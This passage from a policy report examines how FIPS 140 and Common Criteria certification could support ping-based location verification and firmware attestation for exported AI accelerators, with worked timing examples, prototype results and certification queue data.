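Vendors choose one of four security levels. A module can reach different levels in different areas, and its overall level is the lowest of them. Apple, for example, has modules under test with the label "SL2/PHY3", meaning Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. The physical requirements depend on whether the module is a single chip or something larger with a casing:

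| Level | Single chip | Larger module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective layer | Production-grade parts and casing |
| 2 | An opaque coating or package that shows signs of tampering | An opaque casing, with tamper-evident seals or pick-resistant locks on any cover |
| 3 | A hard coating or strong package that an intruder could not remove or penetrate without probably damaging the chip | A strong casing or hard filling; opening a cover erases unprotected keys |
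| 4 | A coating that resists prying and solvents, so that removing it would probably wreck the chip | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases unprotected keys at once |

At Level 3 the vendor must also show that extreme temperatures and voltages do not compromise the module. Level 4 requires active protection against them, and against attackers who induce faults.

These levels suit an owner who is worried about intruders. At Level 2, for example, a broken seal warns the owner that somebody has tampered with the equipment. A smuggler owns the chip, or at least has physical possession of it, and will not report the damage. An export authority that checks chips by ping would not see the broken seal. Remote verification needs protection that stops the attacker from getting a working key, either by erasing the key or by making the chip break first. That protection begins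 at Level 3, though a smuggler can sacrifice some chips while learning how to open one.

Some attackers can extract a chip's signing key without opening the chip, by measuring its power consumption or electromagnetic emissions while it signs. Requirements on such non-invasive attacks are the main technical addition in FIPS 140-3, and laboratories nominally test for them at the higher levels. However, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* page, updated in November 2025, still listed the revised test metrics as a draft from August 2021. A buyer should therefore check the entry for non-invasive security on the individual certificate rather than infer it from the overall level.

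As the security level rises, the vendor's testing also moves from functional testing to low-level testing of components, and its documentation moves from instructions for setting up the module to procedures for delivering it securely (atsec, 2019). Secure delivery is relevant to accelerators because their supply chain is long.

### From the laboratory to the certificate

Before a module can be validated, it needs two other kinds of approval, the first of which is for its algorithms. In the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program, testers run an implementation on set inputs and compare the outputs with expected answers. This should catch a bug that makes a chip's signature routine produce invalid signatures for certain messages, but it does not show whether the signing key is secret.

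The second approval is for the entropy source, the component that supplies randomness for making keys. Its output should be hard for an attacker to guess. The usual measure of this is min-entropy, which is −log₂ *p* bits when the most likely output has probability *p*. For example, a circuit that produces eight-bit numbers but gives the same number half the time has only one bit of min-entropy per output, because an attacker who always guesses that number is right half the time. If an accelerator made its attestation key from such a source, an attacker might be able to compute the key without touching the chip, even if the chip had the strongest coating available. The same weakness would probably affect every chip of that design.

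The rest of the process runs as follows, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*:

1. The vendor hires a laboratory accredited by the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, which NIST also runs. The laboratory tests the module.
2. The laboratory submits its documents to the CMVP with a signed letter recommending validation, and NIST collects a fee for most larger submissions.
3. CMVP staff make a first, targeted check, and the laboratory corrects any problems they find.
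4. The submission waits until reviewers are free. They read it and send the laboratory a consolidated set of comments.
5. The laboratory answers, sometimes after more testing, and the exchange continues until the reviewers are satisfied.
6. After a final check, the CMVP assigns a certificate number and posts the module on its public list.

The waits can be long. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 183 entries on 23 November, and one body reviews them all.

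A full validation normally lasts five years. The CMVP then moves the module to a historical list, which agencies should not use for procurement decisions. The CMVP can also revoke a validation, and a rule change can end a module's active status even if the product stays the same. The *FIPS 140-3* guide from Keyfactor, a security vendor, gave 21 September 2026 as the date when all remaining certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, would become historical.

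Even an active certificate covers only the version the laboratory tested. According to the NIST and Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026), which lists the modules validated that March, a product may claim compliance only while it "continues to use the validated version". The agencies add that they have not tested reliability and give no warranty.

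A vendor that changes a validated module has to go back to the CMVP, although the management manual provides shorter routes for some changes. One is for fixing publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Another, called "Port Sub Chip", is for moving a validated subsystem into a different chip. A vendor might use it for a root of trust, much as it might use the EUCC's rules on composite products.

### One programme, with no duty on anyone else

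US federal agencies that need cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information must use validated modules. The management manual treats information encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. Canada's cyber centre recommends validated modules to its government departments.

No other state has promised to accept FIPS 140 results, and the United States and Canada have not promised to accept any other state's. A ministry in another country can still require "FIPS 140-3 Level 3" in a tender because it trusts the programme, because its suppliers already hold the certificates, or because it has no programme of its own. Such reliance is harder to document than to claim. The testing company Intertek's page *FIPS 140-3 is the de-facto standard to certify cryptography* states that British authorities recommend validated modules, but it attributes the advice to CESG, which became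 part of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in 2016.

Vendors from other countries, including China, can use the programme. The March 2026 certificate includes a software library from xFusion, a Chinese server maker that used to be part of Huawei. In November 2026 modules from Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision were in the review process, although Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, has been on the US export blacklist since 2019. The CMVP judges only whether a module meets the standard. Other parts of government decide whether to trust the company behind it, so an allied buyer should not read a certificate as an American endorsement of the vendor.

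### What ISO/IEC 19790 harmonises

Earlier versions of FIPS 140 set out their own requirements. FIPS 140-3 is a short document that instead refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which grew out of FIPS 140. Any country that adopts the standard now shares the eleven areas, the four levels and most of the tests.

The standard lets each validation authority replace certain annexes with its own rules. NIST has done so for approved algorithms, methods of generating and exchanging keys, operator authentication, and tests for non-invasive attacks. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the third edition of the standard, says in its introduction that conformity does not imply "mutual acceptance of compliant products", because each authority chooses its own approved functions.

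Japan and South Korea each run a national validation programme based on ISO/IEC 19790, with its own certificates and its own list of algorithms. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency has run the Japan Cryptographic Module Validation Program since 2007, using a Japanese version of the standard. Korea's National Intelligence Service oversees the Korean Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which governs what Korean public bodies may buy. Both lists have included ciphers that NIST has not approved. Japan's has included Camellia, from NTT and Mitsubishi Electric, and Korea's includes the Korean ciphers ARIA, SEED and LEA.

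An accelerator vendor could therefore reuse much of its design documentation and physical test evidence in all three programmes, but a certificate from one would not be enough for the others. The vendor's signing module might need a different algorithm for Korea, where foreign products can also face further checks. Reusing evidence saves less work than mutual recognition does, but repeating an evaluation with most of the evidence in hand is easier than starting again under a different standard.

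The programmes can also end up using different editions of ISO/IEC 19790. The CMVP's manual of May 2025 still referred to the 2012 edition, three months after the third edition came out. The newer text matters for AI chips because it defines attestation. A module's attestation record can include hash values (short fingerprints) of its firmware, configuration settings and the state of its fuses. Modules don't have to support attestation, however, and the definition covers the module itself, whereas a regulator would often want to know about firmware running elsewhere on the accelerator.

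### Which AI chips have been through it

Nvidia has taken at least one AI accelerator through the process. Corsec, the consultancy that worked on the project, announced in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100 holds FIPS 140-3 certificate 5446 at Level 2. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* page dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and certificate 5461 to 5 August, so the H100's certificate was probably issued around then. The chip had been under test since February 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, and on sale since 2022.

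Nvidia has since sought validation for a newer product. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026) records that a module called "NVIDIA Vera PSC" reached the CMVP on 21 August 2026 and was under review on 6 November. Vera is the central processor that Nvidia pairs with its Rubin accelerators. By 23 November, the module no longer appeared in NIST's displayed entries. It may have passed, Nvidia may have withdrawn it, or it may have been one of nine entries hidden from view.

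AMD's FIPS 140 record covers other kinds of processors. Its security processor for the EPYC 9000 series, a family of server CPUs, is validated at Level 1 until January 2030, according to NIST's *Certificate #4941*. AMD (2025) published a security policy, the public description of a module, for the corresponding part of the next EPYC generation. The version for a desktop processor was awaiting review in July 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). AMD's Versal chips, which customers can reconfigure for different tasks, have been under test since August 2025. NIST's lists from late November 2026 show no module for Instinct, the AMD line that competes with Nvidia's accelerators, but listing is voluntary, so AMD could be preparing an unlisted one.

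The H100's certificate shows that AI accelerators are not too complicated for FIPS 140. It is less useful as evidence about smuggling, because Level 2 requires little more than tamper evidence against someone who opens the chip.

### Inside and outside the boundary of one accelerator

Suppose an accelerator's root of trust is a small security processor on the chip, and the vendor draws the module boundary around that processor. The module then contains the attestation key, the entropy source, the circuit that computes signatures, the processor's firmware and its command interface. It excludes the thousands of cores that do the AI computation, their firmware, the memory, the driver on the host server and the network card.

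When a trusted server in Singapore sends a location ping, the ping passes through the network card, the host's software and the accelerator's main firmware before it reaches the security processor, which signs it. The signature goes back the same way.

FIPS 140 validation could cover the signing step well. The laboratory would check that the signature algorithm works, that commands cannot simply read out the key, that the processor authenticates new firmware before loading it, and that the package meets the physical requirements of its security level. atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020) notes that FIPS 140-3 also requires a module to indicate when a service uses approved cryptography. A signed reply could therefore, in principle, come with confirmation that the module was in its approved state.

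The location inference depends on many things the laboratory would not examine. The server's recorded position or its clock might be wrong. The standard does not limit how long a signature may take, yet each additional millisecond in the round trip allows the chip to be up to 150 kilometres further away. If the software that converts delays into distances has an error, the inferred location will be wrong even though the signatures are valid.

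Attestation has a similar weak point if the accelerator's main firmware reports its own fingerprint and the security processor only signs it. Compromised firmware can then report a false value, and the validated module will produce a valid signature on it. If the security processor reads and fingerprints the firmware itself, the vendor can put that function inside the module's boundary.

The vendor could draw the boundary around the whole accelerator instead. The certificate would then cover more of the chip, but for every update to the main firmware, the vendor would have to return to the CMVP or ship a version that the certificate does not cover. A small boundary around a signing key is easier to keep validated, but it does not give a regulator assurance about everything that supplies the data the key signs.

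A Dutch ministry considering these accelerators could conclude from the certificate that an accredited laboratory found a particular version of the security processor to meet published requirements at a stated level, and that the CMVP accepted the finding. The ministry's staff would need to compare that version with the one in their racks and read the security policy to find the boundary. They should also read the certificate's caveats. The certificate for AMD's EPYC security processor carries a caveat that there is no assurance of the minimum security of keys "externally loaded" into it. A similar caveat on an accelerator would matter a great deal if the vendor generated attestation keys on its own equipment and injected them at a factory in Taiwan, because the certificate would then offer no assurance about the strength of the keys that sign the location replies.

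The ministry could not conclude that the chip's reported location is correct, that its key would withstand an attack by a well-equipped laboratory in Shenzhen, or that there is no undeclared function outside the cryptographic boundary.

### A joint programme or mutual recognition

A joint programme addresses distrust more thoroughly than the CCRA does. The partners apply the same rules and interpretations, and both normally see the laboratory's report, so neither has to wonder whether the other's officials were lenient. Under the CCRA, a state that recognises a foreign Common Criteria certificate may never see that report. The partners in a joint programme also don't have to cap the depth of the work they accept, so a Level 4 certificate counts as Level 4 in both countries.

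Even so, the CMVP's manual provides for validations in which only one of the two authorities reviews the test report. Its section on these validations includes a subsection on controlled unclassified information, a US category of sensitive government data. If two close allies need this exception, a larger group would need more exceptions for reports that describe how to attack the location check on an AI chip.

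The bigger drawback is that joint programmes are hard to enlarge. After three decades, only two governments sign the CMVP's certificates, while the CCRA has thirty-six members. A new partner would need staff who could review the reports, permission to see vendors' secrets, and a say over rules that American agencies must follow. The United States might offer that to Japan or the Netherlands, but it seems much less likely to offer it to Malaysia, where the location function would run.

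Mutual recognition requires less of its members because each keeps its own certification body and its own law. Eighteen bodies can also share the work that the CMVP does alone. A country that hosts data centres can issue certificates that others recognise, as Malaysia does under the CCRA, whereas under FIPS 140 it can only accept or ignore a decision made by the US and Canada.

That one-sidedness is convenient for Commerce, which could require exporters to keep the keys that sign location replies in a module validated at Level 3 or above without needing an agreement with anyone. Allied governments could rely on the same certificates. But Commerce would then be both requiring the tracking function and vouching for the module, since NIST and the office that administers export controls both answer to the Secretary of Commerce. A host government that suspects the function of doing more than it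 should would have good reason to want a laboratory report from somewhere else.

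## What a laboratory could and could not confirm about a chip's location and attestation

Every ping-based location check depends on the same piece of physics. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If a server sends a chip a message and receives the signed reply *t* milliseconds later, the signal has made the journey twice, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

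*r* = ½ × 200 × *t* = 100*t* kilometres.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses this formula to locate rented GPUs, the type of processor that includes Nvidia's accelerators. It describes the fibre speed as conservative, which is true for ordinary internet traffic. But a smuggler might use microwave links or hollow-core fibre, which carry signals at close to the full speed of light, so the limit that no technology can beat is 150*t* kilometres. It seems unlikely that anyone would build microwave towers across the South China Sea to hide a few racks of chips, but the vendor should still state the assumed speed in the security target.

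### A chip in Kuala Lumpur

Suppose Commerce has licensed an accelerator for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and trusted servers in Singapore, Penang and Bangkok ping it. Cables rarely follow a straight line, so let each route be half as long again as the straight-line distance. Let network queues and the chip's signing time add another 2 milliseconds. The servers would then record roughly these times:

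| Server | Straight-line distance | Cable route | Round trip | Chip is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 310 km | 465 km | 6.7 ms | 670 km away |
| Penang | 290 km | 435 km | 6.4 ms | 640 km away |
| Bangkok | 1,190 km | 1,785 km | 19.9 ms | 1,990 km away |

The chip must be inside all three circles. Their overlap covers most of Peninsular Malaysia, all of Singapore, part of Sumatra and a strip of southern Thailand, so an official could not conclude that the chip is in Malaysia but could rule out China. China's nearest province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through perfectly straight fibre, or 13 by microwave. The Bangkok server doesn't help rule out China because its circle extends beyond Shenzhen, which shows why one nearby server is more useful than several distant ones.

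An operator who has secretly moved the chip to Shenzhen cannot bring it back into the Singapore circle by adding delay. But delay can prevent a test from confirming a chip's true location. If the operator of a chip that never left Kuala Lumpur holds every reply back by 20 milliseconds, the Singapore circle grows to 2,670 kilometres and includes Shenzhen. Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one does not show that it is far away. Officials would need a rule for chips that keep replying slowly, because a damaged undersea cable can produce the same readings as a dishonest operator.

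The circles shrink if the servers are calibrated to normal delays. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design document that draws on interviews with seven professors, describes a method in which the servers ping each other, record each delay against the known distance, and fit a curve that about 95% of the measurements stay within. To locate a chip, each server sends it about twenty pings, keeps the fastest reply, and reads the distance off the curve.

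The curve describes ordinary traffic, with its congestion and detours. An operator who leases dark fibre, meaning cable that carries nobody else's traffic, avoids much of the congestion and many of the detours, so the chip can be further away than the curve allows. A laboratory could defend the 100*t* or 150*t* limit for years, but the tighter estimate depends on the state of the internet that month and on what the smuggler can afford to rent.

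### What the prototypes have shown

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published an early detailed proposal for locating AI chips, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, in 2024. The design document of the same name builds on it. The IAPS paper prefers timing to GPS because an attacker can fake GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and the signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. By its estimate, timing would locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method.

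Someone has since tried the idea on an Nvidia H100. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the prototype rudimentary but successful. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the servers came from Google Cloud Run, an ordinary rental service. The test is decent evidence that existing hardware can take part in such a check. Neither account reports how accurate the prototype was or whether anyone tried to fool it, so the test hardly shows that the check would catch a smuggler.

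According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Nvidia first demonstrated its own delay-based software privately, as an optional update for customers. The company planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, which have more attestation features than earlier generations. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reported that Nvidia also said the software only sends data out and its GPUs contain no kill switch. Those are claims about the product, so a host country could ask a laboratory to check them.

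The most useful published measurements are from Alpay and Alpay, who used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes in known places, to time connections to a rented Nvidia B200. With 168 usable probes, they placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and rejected all eleven decoy sites. With 167 probes, they placed an older V100 only within 270 kilometres, because its nearest honest probe was further away. When they measured from a machine in Sofia to only 30 vantage points, the tightest bound on its location was a circle with a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and they could not rule out Reykjavik.

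The timed replies in the B200 test came from a network port on the host machine, not from the GPU. To link the port to the GPU, Alpay and Alpay measured a pattern of memory delays that differs between GPUs, and argued that a proxy could not reproduce it. But collecting a full pattern takes about 2.5 seconds, which is long enough to forward the request to another continent and back many times. The experiment therefore located a cooperating computer but did not establish that the GPU was in the same building.

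Earlier studies also tested cooperative machines. The design document cites work by Kohls and Diaz, who located internet nodes in Europe to within about 100 kilometres using 80 servers, and achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. That would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it would be much less reliable for chips near a border. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests collecting extra evidence about those chips.

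Some advocates have promised more than timing can easily provide. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, defends the bill with the example of verifying that a chip stays within a 50-mile (80-kilometre) radius. For that, the whole round trip, including the signature, would have to take less than 0.8 milliseconds. A chip that needed 2 milliseconds to sign would fail however close it was to the server.

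A verifier could subtract the normal signing time, but this creates a new vulnerability, as an experiment by Tee and Happel (2026) in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* illustrates. They worried that attackers with physical access could extract a GPU's key using a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. Their alternative identifies the chip by small manufacturing differences. The server sends a random seed, processors on the GPU race to increment a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. The vendor would record fingerprints for many seeds before sale and use each seed only once afterwards, so that an operator could not replay an old answer.

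Tee and Happel tested 24 H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed. They matched 98.8% of single runs to the right GPU, and 100% of pairs of runs when they kept the better match from each pair. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a verifier would have to subtract nearly all of that time. An operator who made the computation 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 kilometres, which is more than the distance from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur. Tee and Happel recognise the general danger and call for testing the method against attacks before anyone deploys it. They have not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable as a chip ages, is moved or heats up.

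Avellar and Grunewald list a full system among methods feasible in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats software-based timing as near-term but finds that versions with strong tamper resistance still need research.

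Cost is a smaller obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In 2024, IAPS had estimated that the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Even the higher estimate is small compared with what the chips sell for.

### How timing compares with other methods

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timing with its rivals in a report called *Tracking AI Chips*. Feldgoise explained the findings in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and applied these four criteria to five categories:

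- physical inspections;
- mail-in inspections, where the owner sends chips to an inspector;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which includes GPS, the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based checks.

Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what the two methods that passed would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario.

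This ranking is robust within the range of conditions the CSET team chose. But a simulation has to assume how often smugglers defeat each method, and nobody has good data on that for ping-based checks, though an evaluation could supply some. Feldgoise also acknowledged that ping-based checks have serious limitations and recommended follow-up inspections.

Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic about mail-in checks. They rate the effectiveness of random return requests as high because an owner with 24 to 48 hours to get a particular chip to a nearby American embassy would struggle if it were in China. They concede that the owner could send a replica or swap serial numbers. In a 2026 case, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of doing this at a larger scale, by showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels after the real ones had gone to China. Requiring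 a fresh signature from a powered-on chip would expose such dummies, so a certified signing function would help inspectors too.

Ping-based checks cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip cannot reply. If smugglers divert it before anyone installs it, the first sign may be that an expected chip never comes online.

### An outline protection profile

The American chipmakers' trade body and other industry groups asked Congress in July 2025 for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process", Transformer reported. A protection profile would be one way to supply the standard, because it would define the same threats and tests for every vendor.

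The laboratory would evaluate the chip's root of trust, the firmware that handles location requests, and the path between them. The profile should treat the host CPU that relays the messages as hostile, because the operator controls it. The assets to protect are the signing key, the firmware, the chip's record of its own identity, and the customer's data.

The assumed attacker would be a smuggler who owns the chips and has High attack potential. The chip would have to provide at least these functions:

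- Each chip has its own signing key, and no command, debug mode or factory tool can read it out.
- The chip signs a reply only to a random number that the server has just sent, and includes its identity and firmware version. An operator cannot then reuse an old reply.
- The chip replies within a stated time, and the vendor also declares the shortest time in which the design could reply.
- The chip accepts new firmware only with the vendor's signature, and refuses to go back to a version with known flaws.
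- If someone opens the package, the chip erases its key or marks all later replies as suspect.
- The location function sends only what the vendor has declared, and cannot slow or stop the chip.

Vendors would need to declare the shortest time a chip can take to sign, because the server may deduct signing time from the measured delay. If the server deducts 5 milliseconds and an operator makes the chip sign in 3, the chip can be 200 kilometres further away than the result indicates. A laboratory can try to speed the chip up by raising its clock rate or cooling it, and the server should never deduct more than the shortest time the laboratory achieves. Deducting nothing would be safer still, but the circle of possible locations would be larger.

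Existing chips would probably not pass all of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the H100 appears to have protection against reverting to older firmware, but that this protection is likely not secure enough.

The profile would also have to list assumptions about the servers' positions, clocks and operators. A server's registered location can be wrong through an honest mistake. One of the 169 probes in the B200 test reported an impossibly short delay for this reason, and Alpay and Alpay had to discard it. The profile needs no assumption about the network beyond the speed of the signal if the verifier uses only the physical limit, but a verifier that uses a calibrated curve has to assume that the operator has no unusually fast connection.

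The last assumption is that a registry links each key to an owner and a licensed site. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, create one. Without it, a server can establish that a chip with a certain key replied from near Singapore, but an official may not know whether that chip should have been there.

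### Which parts a laboratory can test

A laboratory would examine a few sample chips over a limited period, but the check has to work on every chip for years. The table therefore separates the links a laboratory could confirm from those it could not.

| Link in the chain | Who can test it, and when |
|---|---|
| The key resists extraction by a stated attacker | Laboratory, once per design |
| The reply covers the server's fresh random number | Laboratory, once per firmware version |
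| The chip's fastest and slowest signing times | Laboratory, on samples |
| The chip refuses unsigned or outdated firmware | Laboratory, once per firmware version |
| Each chip leaves the factory with its own key | Auditors, during production |
| Servers are in their recorded places and their clocks work | Server operator, continuously |
| Delays are short enough to exclude China | Verifier, at each site |
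| The chip keeps replying | Verifier, continuously |
| The registry lists the right owner and site | Export authority; not a product property |
| The owner or a remote user is breaking the law | Investigators and courts; not a product property |

A result in the laboratory rows can also become outdated. A finding that a key resisted extraction means that the evaluators could not extract it with the techniques and time they had, and someone may publish a better technique the following year.

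The rows on servers and delays need a different kind of test, on working machines in a real data centre. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan for one. The company would install its verification system on two servers with eight H100s each and make three claims about them, including where the computation runs. An independent team would then try to make the system accept false claims. The team would not show Lucid its test plan beforehand, and it would publish the results even if they were bad. Both of those conditions would be worth copying in an official scheme, but two servers at one site cannot represent the network conditions in Malaysia or the Gulf.

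Critics of the bill focus on the bottom rows. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage and a Risk* raises the problem of remote use, with the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This objection is weaker if the aim is only to find chips that have physically gone to China.

The March text of the *Chip Security Act*, which Rehman quotes, mixes these questions by referring to chips that someone has "illegally diverted". A laboratory could assess the evidence that a chip moved, but not whether the move was illegal, since that depends on licences, contracts and what the parties knew.

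### The attestation chain

Attestation is easier to test because it does not depend on network speed, but it relies heavily on the vendor. Nvidia's confidential-computing GPUs, which can keep a customer's data secret from the machine's operator, hash each firmware component at startup and sign the hashes. The verifier checks that Nvidia has not revoked the signing key's certificate, then compares the hashes with reference values signed by Nvidia.

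*cgpu-attest*, an open-source toolkit from doflink, carries out these checks for the H100, H200 and Blackwell chips. For servers with several GPUs, Nvidia's verifier also checks the switches that connect them and whether the layout matches the expected one, according to Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*.

A laboratory could test much of this chain. It could load altered firmware and see whether the measurements change, or present a revoked certificate and see whether the verifier rejects it. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* describes similar work by a security firm on H100s in Google's cloud. That work included checking whether measurements were reproducible and tracing the key hierarchy.

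The laboratory could not confirm that Nvidia will use its signing authority well. Nvidia issues the device certificates and signs the reference values. If it signed a firmware version with an extra function, whether by choice, by mistake or under government pressure, a chip running that version would pass attestation. Intel offers a separate service that can check Nvidia GPUs together with the CPU beside them (Intel, 2026). A second verifier guards against faulty or deliberately false results from the first, but Nvidia alone would still decide which firmware is approved.

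Certification bodies could fill part of that gap by publishing the hash of each firmware version a laboratory has examined. A Malaysian regulator could then check that a chip is running firmware that Nvidia approved and a laboratory evaluated. This may be the most practical use of a certificate for a host country, because it links the certificate for a design to a particular chip. The regulator could also see immediately when an operator had moved to a version that nobody outside Nvidia had tested.

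Attestation also needs services that stay online. The *Confidential Compute Attestation Guide*, written for cloud customers, lists misconfiguration, a genuine security problem and a failed connection to the revocation or reference-value service among the reasons verification can fail. Officials would therefore have to investigate a failed verification before accusing anyone, as they would with a slow ping.

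Even a perfect result would establish which firmware the GPU loaded but reveal little about how someone uses the chip, such as which model it is training. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that an operator with full control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the usage counters on current GPUs, and that the H100 has no sealed log. A regulator who wanted proof of what a chip computes would need features that today's accelerators lack.

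A chip should ideally answer the location check and provide its attestation in one signed reply, so that the operator cannot use one chip to answer the ping and another to attest. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a draft internet standard that would link proof of location to attestation. Laboratories would need a finished standard of this kind before they could test chips from different vendors in the same way.

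### The nearest existing profile

The collaborative protection profile for dedicated security components already covers much of the outline. Its technical community, the Dedicated Security Component iTC, published version 2.0 of the accompanying test document, *Evaluation Activities for collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component*, on 28 October 2024. It is aimed at makers of phones and other hardware devices, and includes tests for key generation and storage, replayed messages, debug modes, firmware updates, physical protection, and roots of trust that measure and report on the device. An accelerator's root of trust would fit the profile fairly naturally.

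The test procedures also look useful. Some tests need access that a production chip does not allow, so the vendor may supply a special version. The evaluators must then make sure that this version does not enforce protections the ordinary one lacks, and that the vendor's test tool performs the action instead of faking a pass. They may also watch the vendor's staff run tests instead of running them independently. That shortcut is reasonable for a phone component, but a foreign government would probably want stricter rules for a key that a smuggler could make millions of dollars by stealing.

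The profile falls short in three places. It requires only AVA_VAN.1, the lightest vulnerability analysis, so evaluators run physical-protection tests but do not have to search for the attacks a well-equipped laboratory could carry out. It lists a test for counting time but none for how quickly the component replies to a remote server. It also depends on users to look after the device. For instance, evaluators check that the manual tells users to keep it under their control during a session, but such instructions offer no protection in a smuggling case, where the user is the attacker.

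A European profile comes closer on attack resistance. It was written by the smartcard industry for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip, was certified by BSI in 2022, and requires AVA_VAN.5. But it is not a collaborative profile, so CCRA members need only recognise the work up to EAL2, and it was never meant to bound a chip's distance from anything. A location profile could combine the assumed attacker and physical tests from the European profile with the attestation and firmware tests from the collaborative one, and add new timing requirements. The CCRA's members would still need to accept a harder vulnerability analysis than any collaborative profile can now include.

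### What "works as claimed" could mean

No laboratory could support a certificate for "verified chip location". It could support a narrower claim, for example that for chip revision B with firmware 3.2, evaluators assuming an attacker of High attack potential found no practical way to produce a valid location reply without the chip that holds the key, and no way to make that chip sign in less than 1.5 milliseconds. The certificate could add that the evaluators found no undeclared data leaving through the location function. It should also list the assumptions about servers and signal speed, and publish the firmware's hash.

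The export authority would have to do the rest of the reasoning. If the Singapore server received a valid reply in 6.7 milliseconds, and the server's recorded position and clock were correct, then the chip whose key signed the reply was within 670 kilometres of the server if the signal travelled by fibre, or about 1,000 kilometres if it travelled at the full speed of light. Either distance rules out China at the time of the ping. The registry might list Kuala Lumpur as the chip's location, and an inspector could visit if the replies stopped.

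## How long certification takes, compared with how fast chips change

A certificate for chip revision B with firmware 3.2 is most useful while data centres are still buying that revision and running that firmware. Whether it arrives in time depends on how long the laboratory takes and how long officials take to review its report. For FIPS 140, the public records are good enough to separate the laboratory's time from the officials' review time.

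### How the FIPS 140 queue grew and then shrank

The CMVP began reviewing modules against FIPS 140-3 in 2022. By the first half of 2024 it had finished only 19, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. The average wait for government review rose from 620 days in December 2023 to 728 days in May 2024, while modules under the older FIPS 140-2 took about 400 days.

In February 2024 the CMVP gave vendors that had submitted a module before 1 January 2024 the option of a provisional validation (later renamed interim validation), which involved a lighter review. Late that year, *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, from the testing laboratory atsec, described the queue as much improved. But a year later Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation for another testing laboratory, Lightship, concluded that the measure had not shortened waits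 significantly. On 24 September 2025 the CMVP had 236 modules in process, laboratories had another 243 under test, and Lawlor estimated that the programme had about 15 staff.

According to Lawlor's slides, the CMVP hoped to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and to clear it by mid-2026, partly through shorter reviews of simple modules such as Level 1 software. A government shutdown that October did not help. Reviewers kept working, but the administrative staff who handled fees did not. The copies of NIST's list that sec-certs saves show that the count rose well into 2026 before it fell:

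| Date | Modules in process at the CMVP |
|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 236 |
| 9 February 2026 | 281 |
| 23 June 2026 | 299 |
| 24 July 2026 | 244 |
| 6 September 2026 | 201 |
| 30 November 2026 | 181 |

The CMVP therefore missed its mid-2026 target. Sec-certs recorded the highest of these counts in late June, and by early September its count had fallen by a third.

Dividing the number of modules in process by the number that leave each month gives a rough estimate of the wait. The two governments issued 48 certificates from August to November 2025, or 12 a month, according to the list from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. At that pace, 236 modules would have taken almost 20 months to clear. Certificate numbers then rose from 5098 on 30 November 2025 to 5501 on 24 August 2026 (the second figure is from sec-certs' *FIPS 140*), or about 46 a month. If the CMVP kept up that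 pace through the autumn, the 181 modules left at the end of November would take about four months to clear.

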